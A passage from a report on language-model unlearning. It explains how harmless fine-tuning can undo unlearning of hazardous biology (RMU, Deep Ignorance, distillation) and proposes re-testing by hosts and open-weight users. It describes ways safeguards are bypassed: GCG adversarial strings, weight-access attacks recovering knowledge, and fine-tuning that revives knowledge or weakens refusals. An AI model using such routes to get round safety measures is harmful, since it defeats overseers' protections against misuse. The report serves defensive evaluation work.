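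The paper attributes the faster relearning to a smoother loss, but Wang and colleagues think ILU also smooths the loss, and cite this as a reason their models learn new tasks well. If both are right, a developer can't predict from smoothness alone whether unlearning will last. It probably matters which loss becomes smoother, and whether it is smoother with respect to the activations or the weights. Either way, a developer who improves a model's handling of innocent questions should test again whether the forgetting survives fine-tuning.

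### Leaving the material out of pretraining

All these remedies start with a model that has already learned the material. The alternative is to filter the material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology and released the resulting model, Deep Ignorance. By the information argument, harmless fine-tuning can't bring back facts that neither the weights nor the new data contain. Researchers still need to test whether the filter caught everything.

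In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Deep Ignorance on GSM8K and compared it with Zephyr-7B after RMU. They used a version of the WMDP biology test in which the model completes each question with the text of an answer instead of picking a letter. They also tried to transfer the filtered model's lack of this knowledge to Zephyr by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The last column gives the average score on MMLU, school mathematics and two tests of common sense before the fine-tuning.

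| Model | Biology before GSM8K training | Biology after | MMLU | School mathematics | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance (filtered pretraining) | 24.6% | 25.2% | 43.3% | 10.6% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr distilled from Deep Ignorance | 31.3% | 32.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% | 51.4% |

The filtered model started at the level of guessing and stayed there. Its gain of about half a point could easily be chance. The RMU model gained eight points, most of them within the first epoch. This gain is smaller than in other experiments on mathematics, perhaps because the test is harder to pass by eliminating wrong options. The table doesn't include the original Zephyr's score on this version of the test, so one can't calculate what share of its lost score the RMU model recovered.

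The filtered model, Deep Ignorance, has much lower general scores than Zephyr, but how much of the gap is due to filtering can't be determined from the table because the two models' pretraining also differed in other ways. A fair comparison would need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The same paper includes a better-matched comparison, on refusals, between SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages into safe text, refusals and educational articles before pretraining.

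After pretraining, SmolLM2 and SafeLM received the same safety training and then one epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K. The share of harmful requests they complied with rose from 2.6% to 14.2% in SmolLM2 and from 0.2% to 0.8% in SafeLM. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on the general tests, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2. SafeLM had learned to refuse, which isn't the same as lacking knowledge, so this is only a parallel to unlearning. The result does suggest that changes made in pretraining withstand harmless fine-tuning better than later ones, but that they can reduce general ability.

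Developers also have to decide what to filter out before pretraining, so filtering can't handle deletion requests that arrive later. A filter may miss relevant passages or remove useful science along with the dangerous material. A model that never learned a subject can still learn it from new data, as the filtered model in *DETER* did with medicine. Filtering therefore protects better against knowledge returning by accident during harmless fine-tuning than against someone deliberately teaching it to the model.

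### Copying a filtered model's ignorance

Distillation could spread the cost of filtering over many models, because one filtered model could serve as the teacher for several others. In the version that Shang and colleagues use, the student writes its own continuations of the training prompts. At each token, the teacher supplies its probabilities for what should come next, and the student moves its own probabilities towards them. A second term trains the student on ordinary instructions to preserve its abilities:

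total loss = α × difference from the teacher + (1 − α) × loss on ordinary instructions

The main experiments used α = 0.7. For hazardous biology, the teacher was Deep Ignorance and the prompts came from the WMDP biology texts. The teacher had never learned the hazardous facts, so its predictions did not train the student to state them.

Having the student write the text seems to matter. When SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM using text that SmolLM2 had written, its harmful compliance after GSM8K training was 5.2%. When SafeLM wrote the text, it was 15.5%, slightly worse than after ordinary safety training. The teacher's text rarely contains the mistakes the student would make, so the student gets little practice in avoiding them.

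The distilled Zephyr model's biology score rose only from 31.3% to 32.0% after fine-tuning, but it started three points higher than the RMU model's. Its school mathematics score was little more than half the RMU model's. The teacher was weak at mathematics, and distillation may have passed some of that weakness to the student along with the ignorance of biology.

The comparison also leaves out ILU, although two of the same researchers had helped to develop it. In its developers' tests on Zephyr, ILU had kept MMLU at 57.6%, about five points above the distilled model, and its unlearning had also held up well after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The distilled model also isn't equivalent to a filtered one, because it began as the ordinary Zephyr, which contained the biology knowledge. Training it to imitate a teacher without that knowledge may have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Fine-tuning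 on one harmless dataset can't show whether the knowledge was erased, and a fairer test would include several tasks and samples from the forget set.

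## What does this mean for open-weight models and hosted fine-tuning?

A developer's safety result for an open-weight model applies only to the copy the developer tested. Anyone can download the weights, train them on harmless data and pass on a model that has regained the forgotten knowledge. Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers supply data and the provider trains and runs the adapted model, is easier to protect because the provider can test every adapted model and can do the unlearning after the customer's training instead of before it. If hazardous knowledge returns by accident, the harm is probably modest, because a company that revives it unknowingly has no reason to ask the model for it. The harm could be greater if private or copyrighted text returns.

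### From the developer's test to a support chatbot

Wang and colleagues point out that unlearning is rarely the last training step in industry, because companies go on to adapt models to their own tasks. Suppose a developer uses RMU to unlearn hazardous biology from an open-weight model, tests the result and publishes the score. A company downloads the model and trains it on past customer conversations so that the model can answer questions about deliveries and refunds. Later the company shares its version, and a second company builds on it.

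The scores below are those of Wang and colleagues' Zephyr model after RMU and, on average, during their six fine-tuning tasks.

| Step | Biology score | Who could notice | Why they probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer unlearns, tests and publishes | 32% | The developer | Nothing has come back yet |
| The company trains on support chats | Rises to about 58% | The company | It tests only how well the model answers support questions |
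| The chatbot goes into service | About 58% | The company's customers | They ask about deliveries and refunds |
| A second company builds on the chatbot | About 58% or more | The second company | It relies on the developer's published 32% |

Wang and colleagues didn't train on support chats, so the 58% is only a plausible figure here. But their six tasks undid RMU to almost the same extent, and support chats have a feature that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* links to fast recovery, since they consist of similar questions whose answers begin with the same stock phrases. (That study didn't test RMU.)

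The developer has the right test and a reason to run it but never sees the company's copy, and the company has no reason to test a delivery chatbot on virology. The published 32% was correct for the model the developer tested, but neither company is using that model.

A developer can also accidentally bring back unlearned knowledge before release, by unlearning first and then training the model to follow instructions. This is much easier to avoid, because the developer only has to test the version it releases.

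### Is anyone relying on unlearning?

In late 2024, Doshi and Stickland wrote that, to their knowledge, no system used the two methods they had tested, RMU and LLMU. That is weak evidence about 2026, since developers may have adopted these or other methods since then and don't have to disclose it. In the studies discussed so far, researchers made the unlearned language models to test the methods. The chatbot story is therefore a forecast of what would happen if a developer relied on unlearning, not a known incident.

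Li and colleagues hoped that the unlearning method they proposed would remove hazardous knowledge from pretrained models before release, so that models built on them wouldn't keep it unintentionally. They also expected it to help against jailbreaks and against customers who fine-tune a hosted model on harmful data. Benign relearning most undermines the hope of removing this knowledge before release, because people release pretrained models so that others can train them further.

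### Copies that the developer can't repair

Once the weights are public, the developer can't test or repair the copies. It can publish a better version, but the old one stays on other people's computers and in the models they have built from it. It also can't add safeguards around the copies, because a company that runs its own copy decides whether to filter what the model writes.

The developer's best opportunity is therefore before release, when it could fine-tune its unlearned model on several harmless datasets, much as customers would, and publish the results next to the usual score. For the model in the table, the model card would give 32% as released and about 58% after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes the model would then at least know that the first figure doesn't apply to its own version. The extra work is small compared with pretraining because the fine-tuning runs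 are short.

The developer could also choose a method that lasts longer, such as unlearning with a penalty for fragility or filtering the pretraining data. Qi, Wei and colleagues call it an open challenge whether safeguards can prevent misuse at all when anyone can fine-tune the model. Barez and colleagues write that existing tamper-resistant methods substantially increase computation and reduce stability and performance on harmless tasks. A developer who uses such a method should still publish its results after fine-tuning.

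### Unlearning after the customer's training

On a hosted service, the provider keeps the weights, so it can run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before deploying the model. Unlearning then also covers any knowledge the customer's data would have revived, and no further training follows that could undo it.

Li and colleagues meant their method to work this way on hosted models. Ordinary users would query and fine-tune a model through an interface, and the provider would apply unlearning after any fine-tuning and before serving the model. One of the paper's authors later wrote in an online discussion that the team had tested the method only with probes and adversarial prompts because it had focused mostly on this case. The many experiments in which harmless training undoes RMU therefore test a different use from the one the team mainly had in mind. But Li and colleagues also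 hoped to clean models before release, and anyone who fine-tunes a released model does so after the unlearning, which is the order that fails.

Those two tests suit a hosted model fairly well, because customers can send it prompts but can't train it after the unlearning. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, and Li and colleagues' probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. Their other test used GCG, an automated search for odd strings of text that make a model answer when it should not. GCG succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but after unlearning the model still wrote gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, though. Łucki and colleagues later recovered knowledge with a modified version of GCG, but their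 attack needs access to the weights, which a hosted customer doesn't have.

Unlearning every adapted model would take extra compute time. Doshi and Stickland needed about twenty minutes for an RMU run and an hour for LLMU, but they made roughly ten runs for each combination of model, method and subject before they found suitable settings. That comes to more than three hours for RMU and ten for LLMU, plus testing. A provider could probably reuse the settings for other customers who started from the same base model, and would then need only one or two runs for each.

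The provider would also have to check that unlearning hadn't harmed the customer's task. RMU only slightly reduced Zephyr's general ability, but when LLMU was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama, the model's MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 51.2%. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational replies, fell from 8.07 to 5.17.

Damage from unlearning could also build up over repeated fine-tuning, if the provider unlearned after each round and the customer continued from the unlearned version. OpenAI lets customers of its hosted service start a new training job from a model they have already fine-tuned, according to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of cumulative loss when a model goes through successive unlearning requests. A provider could avoid it by keeping a private copy of each fine-tuned model from before the unlearning. The customer's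 next round would start from that copy, and the provider would apply unlearning only to the version it deploys.

Some customers need the knowledge that the provider removes. Li and colleagues propose giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model under strict guidelines, with checks on their identity and intent. Any model these users fine-tune would need separate handling, because it is meant to keep that knowledge.

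### What hosted services check

In a 2024 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered hosted fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The brief calls this feature "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails in the base models.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model when training ends. Its guide lists 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content, and OpenAI blocks the model if its failures in a category exceed that category's threshold. None of the categories is specifically about knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts; the guide's example is a question about shoplifting. A broad category for advice that violates OpenAI's policies may also cover dangerous science.

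These checks measure how an adapted model responds to harmful requests. A model that had regained its virology knowledge but still refused dangerous requests would pass, and for many purposes it should. But if the provider relied on unlearning as a backup in case refusals failed, the checks wouldn't detect the loss of that backup, whereas comparing WMDP scores from before and after training would.

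OpenAI also accepts training files with as few as ten examples, though it recommends starting with 50. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo most of RMU's unlearning, but those were general biology papers and the model was much smaller. A provider therefore can't assume that tiny training jobs are safe.

OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of its planned shutdowns, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organizations that had recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to start new jobs, and they will lose access too on 6 January 2027. Models already adapted will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Companies that still want their own model may turn to other hosts or to open weights. If they use open weights, nobody tests the adapted model unless they do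 it themselves.

### Why screening the uploads doesn't help

Some providers also inspect the customer's data before training. According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, a training job fails if the data contain harmful content above a set severity level. The sample error message lists hate and unfairness, self-harm and violence. Microsoft then evaluates the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can use it.

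Screening fine-tuning data is sensible protection against customers who upload dangerous material, but it can't detect benign relearning, because the data contain nothing harmful. School mathematics, film reviews and delivery questions would rightly pass any filter for hazardous biology. A stricter filter could reject data on neighbouring subjects such as general biology, but it would exclude hospitals and schools and still let the mathematics through.

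*Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes a dilemma for providers. They can filter out uploads that overlap with the forgotten subject, but uploads that resemble the forgotten text only in form look harmless and are harder to detect. Rejecting them would annoy customers with ordinary needs, and accepting them could bring the knowledge back. If the provider had used RMU, the dilemma would be worse than the paper suggests. All six of Wang and colleagues' tasks undid RMU's unlearning, so the provider would have to reject almost every upload.

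A provider could instead sample each upload, calculate how closely the changes it would make to the unlearned model's weights match those from the forgotten text, and examine uploads with a high value further. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used this measure only to explain its results on invented authors, and nobody knows what value would be worrying for hazardous biology. Running the training job and testing the resulting model would be simpler, and the provider needs to do both anyway.

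### How much harm an accident could do

The harm depends on who would ask for the revived knowledge and what other sources they have. The delivery company wouldn't ask for it, and though its customers might occasionally try the chatbot on other subjects, few would want to know about pathogens.

A determined person could recover the knowledge more directly by fine-tuning an unlearned open-weight model on hazardous text, which undid RMU completely in Wang and colleagues' test. If the developer has also released the original model, they could use that instead. Everyone can still download the original Zephyr, so a chatbot that regains Zephyr's biology knowledge gives people nothing they couldn't already get. An accidental return matters more if the developer never released the original and outsiders have had only the unlearned version.

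Between these two cases are people who would misuse a model but can't train one. Unlearning protects mainly against them, since they depend on models that other people run. If many companies unknowingly offer fine-tuned models that have regained the knowledge, these people need to find only one. This is the strongest reason to worry about knowledge returning by accident, and it applies more to public chatbots than to a model that sorts a company's invoices.

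Other safeguards may still stop them, though Łucki and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal training too. Fine-tuning doesn't change safeguards outside the weights, such as the safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring that OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists among those the company applies. A company that runs open weights could add a similar filter, but would have to know that it needed one.

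Private and copyrighted text can cause harm even if nobody intends to misuse the model. A company could accidentally revive unlearned news articles through fine-tuning, as happened with pronoun training in Wang and colleagues' work, and then publish them as its chatbot's answers. If the unlearned material included someone's address or medical history, an ordinary question about that person might reveal it.

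### Who has a duty to check

The law could assign the testing to whoever modifies the model, but it is hard to decide how much modification should count. A rule that applies only when the new training uses a large share of the original computation would miss accidental reversals of unlearning, which take very little. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act set such a threshold, indicatively a third of the original model's training computation. If that threshold still stands, no ordinary fine-tuning run would come near it, and the company doing the fine-tuning wouldn't count as the provider of a new general-purpose model.

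A rule based on what has changed would fit better. It could require developers who claim a safety benefit from unlearning to publish the test behind the claim, and companies that train the model further to repeat the test or stop citing the result. This would add little work, since the test is already written and takes little computing.

If a developer unlearns someone's personal data at their request and a company's harmless fine-tuning brings the data back, it is hard to say whether the developer never deleted the data or the company restored them. The experiments with reference models favour the first view, that the data were in the weights the whole time, because the later training supplied none of the returned information. Barez and colleagues note that checks on a model can give only probabilistic assurance, so the developer could not have been certain of the deletion even before the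 company's training.

### A re-test after fine-tuning

Whoever trains an unlearned model further should test it again afterwards. On a hosted service that would be the provider, and with open weights it would be the company doing the fine-tuning. The procedure below combines the checks that the studies used. The cut-off for chance in the example was calculated for this report.

**When to test.** The test should follow every step that changes the weights, including a second round of fine-tuning and rounding the weights to save memory, and it should cover the exact version that goes into service. OpenAI, for example, saves a copy of the model at the end of each epoch and lets customers use any of the last three, because the final copy may have memorized the training data. The recovery of unlearned knowledge can fluctuate, so a result for one copy may not hold for another.

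**Which models to compare.** A score for the adapted model alone is hard to interpret. Four scores are much more useful:

| Model | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| Original model | How much there was to forget |
| Unlearned model, before the new training | How much unlearning had removed |
| Unlearned model, after the new training | What the model in service can do |
| Original model, after the same training | Whether the new data affect the biology score by themselves |

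The provider of a hosted model has all of these or can make them. A company working with open weights may have only the unlearned model, so the developer should publish the original model's score.

The main test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, scored by the probabilities the model gives the four options. Doshi and Stickland's rephrased questions and five solved examples are a useful addition, since fine-tuning on support chats may have changed how the model responds to a bare multiple-choice question. The tester should also have the model write some answers, because multiple-choice and written scores can differ widely, as they did for RMU in Hu and colleagues' experiment. MMLU shows whether fine-tuning has repaired general damage from unlearning. For copyrighted or private text, the test should cover both exact wording and questions about the content, since either can return without the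 other.

Suppose the original model scores 64% on WMDP biology, the unlearned model 32%, and the support chatbot fine-tuned from it 45%. The recovered share is (45 − 32) / (64 − 32), or about 41%. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two lower scores is about 1.9 points, even if we treat them as independent. A rise of less than four points could be chance, but the 13-point rise here is too large for that. If the MMLU score has barely changed, a general recovery in ability doesn't explain the rise. If the same training leaves the original model at 64%, the support chats probably didn't teach it biology either. If both hold, the company should treat the unlearning as partly undone.

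A model pretrained on filtered data, such as one from Deep Ignorance, would be a better control than the original model, which already knows most of the biology. Running this control for every customer would be excessive, but it could settle a disputed case.

The tester should rerun the comparison models each time instead of relying on old scores. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed the company's safety checks although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply mentioned that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. Without new comparison scores, a customer can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

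If unlearned knowledge returns after fine-tuning, a provider can run unlearning on the adapted model again and retest it, including on the customer's own task. A company using an open-weight model could do the same if the developer had published its unlearning code and data, or it could put a filter in front of the model. It could also consider whether a support chatbot needs such a capable model.

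Passing the re-test shows only that this particular training didn't bring the knowledge back. Testing whether the knowledge was erased is harder, because some tests of unlearning add a substantial amount of new information to the model, as Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. But the four scores are enough for a company to check whether its own training has undone someone else's unlearning.
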